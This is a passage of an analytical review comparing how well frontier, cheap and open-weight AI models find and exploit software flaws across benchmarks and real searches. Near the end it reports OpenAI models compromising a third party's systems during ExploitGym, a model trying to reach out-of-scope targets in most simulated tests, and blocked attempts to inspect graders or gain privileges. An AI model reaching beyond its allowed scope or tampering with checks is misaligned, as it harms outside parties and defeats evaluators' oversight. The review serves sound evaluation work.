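Semgrep also tested models on the type of flaw that lets one customer of a web shop see another's invoices. The flaw is a missing check, so the code contains no dangerous operation for a model to recognise.

In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 achieved an F1 score of 39% with little more than a prompt. F1 combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reported flaws that are real. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models. Semgrep's product, which directs the model to each relevant place in the code, scored 53% or 61% depending on the model it used. The result favours open-weight models but is weak evidence about small ones, since GLM-5.2 has roughly 750 billion parameters. It also comes from one run on one dataset.

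Semgrep's follow-up, *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), ran five models five times each on the hardest project in the company's collection, which has 27 known flaws of this type. A single scan found about 15% of the flaws. All 25 scans together missed 19 of the 27, and Semgrep's own product found only two of those 19.

The models were much better than AISLE's small ones at recognising a repair. When Semgrep fixed the flaws the models had found and scanned the code again, they no longer reported them. Larger models can therefore avoid false alarms on repaired code, at least for this type of flaw. Precision still varies between models. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026) describes another open-weight model whose results look strong only if its wrong findings are ignored.

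### Ten inexpensive models and 95 flaws

Most of the tests so far involved a handful of flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 July, is much larger. It uses 95 CVEs from eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL, the download tool curl and several web applications. All the researchers had ties to AISLE, and they ask readers to treat the benchmark as a vendor's work. AISLE's AI system found all the flaws, so the set may be easier for AI than a typical sample.

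The ten models were inexpensive, at $0.03 to $1.50 per million input tokens. Five were open-weight models with between 21 billion and 284 billion parameters, and five were the cheaper versions of proprietary models. For every CVE, each model made four passes over the code with an AI-written briefing on it, which was the main condition, and four without the briefing, for a total of 7,600 runs. After several rounds of AI review, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compared the remaining findings with the answer key. It accepted a finding only if the location, cause, conditions for attack and consequences all matched.

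GPT-5.6 Luna found the most flaws, 65 of the 95 in at least one of its four passes, with or without the briefing. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62 with the briefing and 56 without. GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest open-weight model, found 40. The confidence intervals for Luna and DeepSeek overlap heavily, so their order could easily be due to chance.

These are impressive results for cheap models on real code. But Simecek and colleagues did not run a frontier model in the same scaffold, so this study also doesn't show whether the cheap models match frontier models or, if not, how far behind they are.

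Every model found more flaws when run repeatedly. Four passes found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one, and a single pass found on average 68% of what four passes found. Mixing models helped a little more. One pass from each of the four best models would be expected to find 68 flaws, while four passes by Luna found 65. Three inexpensive models found 70 in a total of twelve passes for $66, about half the $128 cost of Luna's four passes.

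In the main condition, 11 of the 95 flaws were missed by all ten models, and without the briefing, 16 were. Ten flaws went undetected in all 80 runs that the models made on each. More runs by the same models might eventually find some of these ten, but the success rates must be very low.

The models did much worse on C, the language of most operating systems and many encryption libraries. The middle-ranking model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. The best model on C found 28 of 45 flaws, or 62%. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C code.

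The types of flaw differ between languages, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Among flaws in permission and login checks, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw, while only 3.0 found each C flaw. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in C the evidence often lies outside the files the model was given. Flaws in longer files were also harder to find. The headline figure of 65 out of 95 is therefore better evidence about web applications than about the kind of system software in which Mythos found its best-known flaws.

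In the main condition, the models reported 4.1 distinct findings for each CVE they rediscovered, compared with 3.4 without the briefing. A person could review that many. The unmatched findings may include real flaws missing from the answer key, but nobody checked.

This low number depends on a lot of help from the researchers. For each CVE, they used the answer key to choose one to seven files for the model to examine, with a median total of 911 lines, and always included the main flawed file. In a real search, most files contain no such flaw but can still produce findings. If only one set of files in a hundred had a flaw and the others produced findings at the same rate, a reviewer would face about 400 findings per rediscovered CVE. AISLE's kernel scan suggests the true number would be lower, since it produced only hundreds of findings from 35,000 files. Neither test measured how many false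 alarms a scanner raises on code known to be sound.

### Known answers and AI opinions as the check

In nearly all of these tests, success meant matching a flaw the evaluators already knew about, and even that check could go wrong. Semgrep scored answers on the OpenBSD flaw partly by looking for key terms, so DeepSeek R1 got full marks for answering that the code was safe. David and Gervais built an automatic grader but did not use it for their main results, because keyword matching couldn't reliably tell the target flaw from others in the same file. In HoF-Bench, nobody audited the AI judge's decisions, and the judge came from the same developer as several of the models it graded.

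When the scanners described here search for unknown flaws, they can check their findings only against another AI opinion. The AI reviewer in David and Gervais's test sometimes confirmed findings that were not the target flaw. In HoF-Bench, longer review made little difference to the number of rediscoveries. Across both conditions, the models made 974 with one round of review and 1,007 with three rounds and a final decision. Of the 645 findings that the longer review rejected but a shorter one would have kept, 70 matched a real CVE.

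The models in these tests had no verifier that ran the code, which would have given them much firmer evidence. The results therefore mostly measure how well the models recognise flaws when reading code, and don't show how far a verifier could raise a small model's performance. AISLE's 26-year-old memory error is a partial exception. GPT-5.4 nano flagged it, and AISLE, not the scanner, then produced a test that triggered the overflow under AddressSanitizer. Fort thinks stronger models like Mythos may still have a real lead in turning flaws into exploits.

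The HoF-Bench models did worst on C. A sanitizer could help remove false findings about memory errors in that language if the system could produce an input that triggers the suspected error. It would not recover the nine C flaws that none of the ten models reported.

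## Exploit benchmarks in which every model has the same verifier

If a good verifier could make up for a weak model, models with the same verifier would get similar results on exploit benchmarks. A wide gap between them would count against the parity claim.

CyberGym covers the confirmation stage, where a model must trigger a known flaw. Three other benchmarks require a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far models get with 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped to develop, covers smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an updated version of SCONE-bench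 with 12 contracts whose exploitation became public after 1 January 2026.

### What the checks require and who can use them

| Benchmark | What the automatic check requires | What the model receives | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | An input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one | A description of the flaw and the source code | About 100 steps and $2 |
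| ExploitBench | Up to 16 demonstrated capabilities, ending with running the attacker's own code | A description, the source code and the developers' repair | 300 turns, three runs |
| ExploitGym | A secret string that the model can read only by running code with forbidden privileges | A description, the source code and an input that triggers the flaw | Two hours, one run |
| SCONE-bench | Money taken from the contract in a simulation | The contract, with no description of the flaw | Eight runs |

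ExploitBench comes closest to pure generate-and-verify. The model can run the grader any number of times within its 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one tool use. The grader reports which capabilities a submission has demonstrated but does not explain what went wrong. It runs each submission three times under randomised conditions and credits a capability only if all three runs succeed.

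In ExploitGym, an agent can reset the target after a failure, and obtaining the secret string confirms that it has run forbidden code. The agent doesn't receive the AI judge's later verdict on whether it used the intended flaw. In SCONE-bench, the simulated balance shows whether the theft worked. In CyberGym, an agent can observe that an input caused a crash, but without the repaired version of the program it can't check whether the input triggered the right flaw.

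All four benchmarks use resettable targets, which suits weak models, but the budgets allow far fewer attempts than a determined attacker could make.

### The gap widens as the task gets harder

The table shows ExploitBench results from the plain runs, in which the scaffold gave no coaching. Each column gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached the column's level in at least one of three runs. V8's sandbox confines the damage from a flaw to one area of memory.

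| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained control beyond it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
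| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Every model produced input that reached the flawed code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. This is unsurprising, since each model had the developers' fix, which showed where that code was. The models' results differed more at higher levels, and only Mythos Preview reached the top level. Anthropic tested its own models, and Cheng and colleagues say that the benchmark's developers verified the results.

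Mythos Preview reached the top level on 16 flaws when the scaffold coached it during the run, and on 21 when plain and coached runs are combined. GPT-5.5, the only other model to reach that level, did so in OpenAI's Codex, a proprietary scaffold. Lee and Brumley credit it with one flaw, while Cheng and colleagues, writing a week later, count two on the public leaderboard.

The Codex result gives some idea of how much a better system adds when the verifier stays the same. With Codex, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 20 flaws instead of 13, and the average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10. Coaching raised the number of flaws to 22, but it cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8, partly because more runs ended early with technical errors. Neither Codex nor coaching brought GPT-5.5 close to 18 full exploits.

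On the one flaw that both models exploited in Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5's successful Codex run cost $17.80, while the median cost for Mythos Preview was $43. The weaker model in a good scaffold can therefore cost less to use on a flaw it is able to exploit, though Mythos Preview succeeded in all three of its runs on this flaw.

ExploitGym shows a similar gap on a much larger set of tasks. The table shows how many secret strings each model captured by any route, and the number of successes in which the judge agreed that the model had used the intended flaw. The costs per success are estimates based on the average cost per task, which Wang and colleagues do not give for Mythos Preview.

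| Model | Scaffold | Strings captured | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 226 | 157 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 210 | 120 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 65 | 54 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 36 | 15 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 18 | 12 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 9 | 7 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 11 | 4 | $1,435 |

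Mythos Preview succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.6 with the same check and the same scaffold. The two models averaged almost the same number of calls per task, 289 and 286, so the number of calls does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. One file seems unlikely to account for a tenfold difference.

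GLM-5.1 was the second cheapest model to run, at about $6 per task, but it cost the most per success. GPT-5.5 cost the most per task of any model with published costs, but the least per success.

Some of the low scores reflect a model's willingness to continue as well as its skill. Opus 4.7 averaged only 54 calls per task, and it and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that the flaw was unexploitable. They may sometimes have been right, since ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that they think only 60–70% of the flaws permit a full exploit. GPT-5.4 also refused 36 tasks, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. A scaffold could in principle correct early stopping, but Opus 4.7 still produced no full exploit when ExploitBench's coaching urged it to continue.

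Wang and colleagues ran the main test with standard defences, such as V8's sandbox, turned off. They then turned the defences on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 again, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 120, and GPT-5.4 solved 3 of 54. The other four models solved none. The defences widened the gap between the models, although the agents still had to retrieve the same kind of secret string.

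The models differ much less on CyberGym. *Section 3*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), gives scores of 83% for Mythos Preview, 67% for Opus 4.6, 65% for Sonnet 4.6 and 51% for Opus 4.5. Epoch AI uses a revised figure of 74% for Opus 4.6. Scores close to the maximum leave little room for a gap, so it helps to compare the odds (successes per failure). With the original 67% figure, Mythos Preview's odds on CyberGym were 2.4 times those of Opus 4.6, while on ExploitGym they were about 12 times as high. Both benchmarks have a reliable mechanical check, so the check can't explain why ExploitGym separates the models so much more. ExploitGym's task, building an exploit, is harder than CyberGym's, which is triggering a crash.

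On SCONE-bench, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next model. That margin overstates the gap in skill, because a few valuable contracts can account for most of the money. Opus 4.7 missed at least one contract, and the remaining models each missed at least two. Cheng and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so the result doesn't show how well cheap models from other developers would do.

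### More time and more attempts

A larger budget than these benchmarks allow might let a weak model catch up. Wang and colleagues partly tested this by raising the time limit for two models from two hours per task to six. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still adding successes when time ran out. Like the token-budget experiments, this suggests that a single longer attempt mostly benefits the stronger model.

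Lee and Brumley also doubt that more turns would help the weaker models. Those models' runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas most would have ended at the 300-turn limit if the limit had been the problem. Mythos Preview usually finished between turns 110 and 200 on the flaws that it fully exploited.

Nobody has properly tested whether weak models succeed on these tasks when given many separate attempts. On ExploitBench, Haiku 4.5 made 123 plain runs, three on each flaw, and none produced a full exploit. Even with an average success rate of 2.4%, it would fail in all 123 runs about one time in twenty. For the average price of one Mythos Preview run, an attacker could buy about 250 Haiku runs. If Haiku's success rate on a given flaw were only 1%, 250 runs would give a 92% chance of an exploit.

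Haiku's results at the intermediate levels make this hopeful calculation less plausible. Haiku triggered only five of the flaws and never gained any control inside the sandbox, so it failed at least two levels below a full exploit. Its real success rate on most of these flaws is probably far below 1%. The calculation is more relevant to a model such as GPT-5.5, which came within one capability of a full exploit in a plain run and achieved one in Codex.

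Using several models also helps. All the ExploitGym runs together, including the six-hour ones, solved 239 tasks, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview in two hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on noticeably different sets of flaws, so an attacker with a reliable check could run both and keep whatever worked. However, those two models accounted for most of the 239 solved tasks.

### From a crash to an exploit

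Anthropic has made two further comparisons of how well the same models find or trigger flaws and how well they exploit them. The first used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, the newer Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

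The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the current version of the test. Anthropic gives each model five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash. To succeed, the model has to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. The test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so a success is not a complete attack on Firefox.

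Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of attempts, Mythos 5 in 88.4%, and Opus 5, a cheaper general-purpose model, in 52.4%. If partial control also counts as success, the rates were 90.0% for Mythos 5 and 87.2% for Opus 5, so most of the difference between those two models arose at the final stage.

The second comparison takes its name and targets from Google's OSS-Fuzz. A model receives an entry point into a fully patched open-source program and has to find a flaw without any clues, then get as far as it can towards an exploit. Scoring is automatic and ranges from a simple memory crash to taking control of what the program does next. The current version has about 830 entry points from 228 projects.

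| Model | Attempts that caused at least a crash | Attempts with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

The three models were about equally good at causing crashes. The difference between 17 and 13 top scores could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 17 and 4 probably isn't. Both tests use a mechanical check, yet on both tests the models differ much more in how many exploits they build than in how many flaws they reach.

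Only recent, strong models perform equally well at the lower level. Epoch AI reports that the slightly older Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 61.5% of attempts. All the entry points Anthropic chose also had known inputs that crashed the program, so the crash rate is a poor guide to how well the models would do on code with no known crashes.

In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes the model as not specifically trained for cyber tasks, so its weakness at exploits may be due to its training rather than its size or price. If so, a small model with specialised training might do better than a general-purpose model of the same size, but none of these benchmarks includes a small specialised model.

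### Later models and contaminated tests

In May 2026, no publicly available model could reliably get past V8's sandbox. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI made five attempts per flaw and gave full credit if the model ran its own code in any of them. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs. The grader was essentially the same as in May, so most of the improvement must have come from the models.

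Some of Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench may have come from memory. The V8 flaws in ExploitBench are old enough for discussions of them to be in a new model's training data, and OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. It therefore built a new version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The two scores may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI describes results on the new version as rates of full exploits, while the 100% comes from a scale that also gives credit for partial progress. Even so, a drop this large suggests that the perfect score is weak evidence of how well Astra can exploit unfamiliar flaws.

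On ExploitGym, noze reports a score of 42.4% for Astra, compared with 17% for Mythos Preview in the original study. The test conditions differed, because OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and limited the number of tokens instead of the time.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench compares two models on 22 targets. The models are unlikely to remember the flaws, because all but one were unknown to the software's developers at the time of the test. The model receives the source code and has to retrieve a secret string, which gives a clear check of success. Astra succeeded on ten targets and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one. A few months of progress in models therefore made a tenfold difference, though the exact ratio is very uncertain with so few targets.

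### Success through the wrong flaw

When an evaluator is testing one particular flaw, a crash or secret string obtained through another flaw counts as a false acceptance, even though an attacker would not care which flaw gave access.

CyberGym guards against this by also running each input on the repaired program, but Epoch AI thinks the instructions don't make it clear enough that only the intended flaw counts. It cites Anthropic's report that frontier models cause some crash at least 95% of the time when any crash counts. A model may therefore lose points for misunderstanding which crash the evaluator wanted. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, and it considers the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score nearly as high as they can. Anthropic has since stopped reporting CyberGym scores because of this saturation.

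The problem is much larger in ExploitGym. In 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 captures and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226, the agent succeeded by an unintended route. Usually it had found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In rarer cases it concluded that the intended flaw was unusable and searched the program for a new one. The two models are nearly level if every capture counts. The unintended captures show skill at finding flaws as well as exploiting them, so a count that excludes them understates what an attacker could do with either model.

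To test ExploitGym's AI judges, Wang and colleagues had two experts label 58 runs by hand. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. One based on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, wrongly accepting two of the 28 exploits that had used another flaw. The Opus judge alone scored the runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. At its measured error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have been wrongly accepted, too few to matter for the comparison. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, each model judged its own exploits, and Anthropic reports no separate error rate for models judging themselves.

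ExploitBench uses no AI judges. Its randomised repetitions deny credit to answers that work only once, including, in the plain runs, 429 submissions that contained fixed values. The grader's protections also blocked 21 attempts to inspect it, gain extra privileges or write to forbidden files. Lee and Brumley argue that checks designed this way need no later filter for unintended shortcuts.

OpenAI found a counterexample in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used it to run its own code. ExploitBench compares the vulnerable and repaired versions only at the level where a model triggers the flaw. At the top level, the grader checks that the model's code ran, regardless of how the model got it to run. OpenAI also replaced part of the public grader for *SEC-bench Pro*, which did not accurately determine whether a crash came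 from the intended part of the code. An AI agent now reviews the evidence instead, which makes the check more accurate but less mechanical.

SCONE-bench doesn't have this problem, because evaluators don't specify a flaw and any theft that works counts. Its test of success is therefore closer to an attacker's own.

A verifier can also lead a model to look for the answer outside the task. In July 2026, OpenAI models working on ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the incident as a sign of how far agents may go to get what they need to complete an evaluation. OpenAI later built simulated versions of the hardest tasks with tempting targets nearby. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The revised ExploitGym keeps the agent offline, which protects other people's systems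 and makes a captured string better evidence of skill.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most of the strongest results so far come from closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. AISI matched each one to the closed model with the most similar results and measured the time between their release dates. It concludes that the leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

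The shorter lags come from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. Every model made five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber tasks even at its release. The headline range therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on networks.

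The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full network run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on narrow tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 in one pair, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek $0.28 in the other. The per-task figures therefore leave out the cost of failed attempts, which made GLM-5.1 so expensive per success on ExploitGym.

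An attacker could make about 70 DeepSeek runs on the network for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help only if DeepSeek sometimes got past the step where it usually stalls. AISI cannot tell from its results whether the models stalled because they lacked the security skill for that step or because they could not sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might fix the planning problem.

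AISI says it probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It found that a budget of 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 narrow tasks did not change the matches between models.

The estimate also relies on a comparison with closed models released no later than February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump those two made. Epoch AI has tried to measure that jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

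Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's networks, so the index is not independent support for those individual benchmarks. It does help explain why the two models looked about equal in some early comparisons. Some evaluators had tested an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several of the older benchmarks were too close to saturation to separate the models.

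We can't learn much about small models from either study, since even the cheaper GLM-5.2 is very large. The cheapest models on ExploitBench give a better idea of what a small model can do with an excellent verifier, and they did badly.

### Stages limited by the model and stages limited by the system

Success at building exploits against well-defended software seems to depend mainly on the model. On ExploitBench, with the same grader available throughout, a better scaffold gained GPT-5.5 one or two full exploits, while Mythos Preview achieved 18 without that scaffold. Several months later, newer models did much better with essentially the same check. Having a verifier did not make the models perform equally well in these tests, though an agent still needs one for this work to know which of its partial steps have succeeded.

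How much the choice of model matters for triggering known flaws depends on the target. Recent strong models do about equally well on the open-source programs in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, so an attacker or defender would gain less there from switching to the best model than from better targeting or more attempts. The model still matters a great deal on V8, where one model triggered 5 flaws and another triggered 37.

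The benchmarks provide less evidence about finding flaws, because most of them give the model a flaw to exploit. SCONE-bench and Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test require the model to search for one, but their scores don't separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. Tests of small models on isolated code suggest that the system contributes a lot to the search by choosing where to look and rejecting false reports.

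In simulated networks, both the model and the token budget make a large difference to the scores. The stalls that AISI reports are unexplained, so a better scaffold might help. These networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the scores probably overstate the capability of unreliable models.

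## Reports from searches of real software

Unlike the evaluators who run most benchmarks, a team that searches current software has no known answers to check reported flaws against. It has to establish whether each flaw is real and whether it matters for security. A program can often determine the first but seldom the second.

### Anthropic's searches for memory errors

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes searches that Anthropic ran in the weeks before it announced the model. Mythos Preview worked on a private copy of each program, which it could run to test suspected bugs. The team looked mainly for memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm that one has occurred.

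About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old flaw that others later used to test small models. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library, cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws. Fuzzers had missed one FFmpeg flaw since 2010. Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg, which they credit to the sanitizer.

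An earlier search with Opus 4.6 gives the clearest confirmation rate. Anthropic sent 112 bug reports to the developers of Firefox, and all 112 bugs were real. This is the expected result when a verifier almost never accepts a wrong candidate. The figure covers only the reports that Anthropic sent, so it doesn't measure how many wrong guesses the model made.

A real memory error can still be unimportant. For example, Carlini and colleagues think the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Anthropic therefore had a model screen the findings for importance, then paid security professionals to check the most serious ones by hand. Across 198 reports, the professionals gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and came within one level 98% of the time. Anthropic says that if this agreement held for its other findings, it would have over a thousand more critical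 vulnerabilities. When it published, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, so outsiders could check very little of what it reported.

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but that figure is misleading on its own because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Anyone who wanted the flaw would have had to pay for all the runs, so the total of nearly $20,000 is a much fairer price for it. If the other findings are also worth having, the cost of each is lower. With 40 findings, it would be about $500.

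Even the total cost of a search is only a rough guide to what a second search would cost. Suppose every run costs $20 and has the same chance of finding the flaw. The expected cost of finding it is $6,000 if that chance is one in 300 and $60,000 if it is one in 3,000. A thousand runs could easily produce a single success at either rate.

These searches show how useful a sanitizer is to a strong model. Both models were at the frontier when Anthropic used them, so we can't infer from the results how a small model would have done with the same sanitizer.

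### Exploits on a personal budget

In January 2026, Heelan reported a much smaller experiment in which agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He set six scenarios with different defences and aims, such as writing a file or opening a command shell. An exploit succeeded if it did something QuickJS normally can't do, and a program could check this.

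Each agent had ten runs per task, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, or about $30 with Opus 4.5. Together the agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four, mostly in less than an hour. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents at once and estimates the true cost was closer to $150.

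He cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex. He also notes that the exploits relied on known gaps in the defences, which human exploit writers also use, and did not break any defence in a new and general way. The difference in size and complexity seems to have mattered, since most models tested on Chrome's engine a few months later produced no full exploits.

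Heelan would like AI companies to report how many tokens they spent attacking hard, real targets and how many exploits they found, even if they found none. Such reports would include the number of attempts, which most accounts of successful searches leave out.

### An open-weight model in a discovery workflow

In a 2026 article for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the security researcher Niels Provos describes a flaw-finding system that can run on different models. The OpenBSD flaw was in code that Provos himself had added in 1998. His system recognised the flaw with Sonnet 4.6, but he had to switch to Opus 4.6 and guide it by hand to confirm the flaw by running the code.

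Later searches needed less guidance. With the open-weight GLM 5.1, the system found an 18-year-old memory flaw in a widely used library and produced a test that a sanitizer confirmed. The system found other unreported flaws or significant bugs in three more projects that had been through years of fuzzing and security review.

An investigation cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet, each using roughly 10 million tokens. GLM 5.1 has a lower price per token, but it averaged 27 million tokens over five runs, so its cost was close to Sonnet's.

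This is good evidence that a model well below the frontier can find a serious flaw in real software when it can check its own work. However, Provos gives no overall success rate, and he used the stronger Opus 4.7, along with his own analysis, to judge how serious the flaw was. GLM 5.1 is also not small. It ran on its developer's hardware, and a smaller model he tried, a compressed version of Qwen 3.5, could not run the workflow.

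### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, provides a count of wrong answers, which companies' accounts usually lack. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, systems from seven teams searched real open-source projects for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in these projects. Each system combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. To prove a flaw, it had to submit an input that made the program fail.

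According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43. DARPA had originally counted 70 planted flaws but later corrected the number. By DARPA's count, the teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 real flaws, 12 of which the teams repaired, in *SoK*, a study based on the competition's records.

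The table, which lists the teams in order of final rank, uses Zhang and colleagues' figures and leaves out duplicate submissions.

| Team | Proofs submitted | Proofs accurate | Repairs submitted | Repairs accurate | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 100% | 37 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 31 | 90% | 24 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 55 | 62% | 63 | 32% | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 35 | 80% | 60 | 23% | $75,400 |
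| Shellphish | 31 | 90% | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45 | 91% | 4 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 100% | 3 | 33% | $7,800 |

Overall, about 84% of the proofs were accurate. The rest were inputs that did not reproduce a failure when the organisers tried them, so even a mechanical check can produce different results on two machines. Only about half of the repairs were accurate, but the organisers also counted working repairs as inaccurate if they were redundant.

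DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that this is the average cost per success of any kind. A success could be a proof, a repair, a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these. One flaw could therefore produce several successes.

The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. The total works out to about $6,600 per planted flaw found, or $5,000 if DARPA's 18 real flaws are counted too. The $152 figure is also hard to reconcile with the total. At $152 each, $359,000 would have paid for about 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 correct submissions. Duplicates may explain the difference.

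The language models were responsible for only part of the result. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of that advantage. For 15 of those 22 flaws, the task specified which code had recently changed, which narrowed the search.

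The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, avoided the most expensive reasoning models and gave mid-priced ones small, well-defined jobs. Trail of Bits (2025) reports a cost of $181 per competition point. By the same calculation, the winner paid about $263 and third-placed Theori $151. These results fit the idea that a good system can make up for a cheaper model, but the ranking is weak evidence for it because several systems, including the runner-up's, stopped working partway through the final, and Zhang and colleagues found that reliability had a large effect on the scores.

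### Confirmed bugs that were not vulnerabilities

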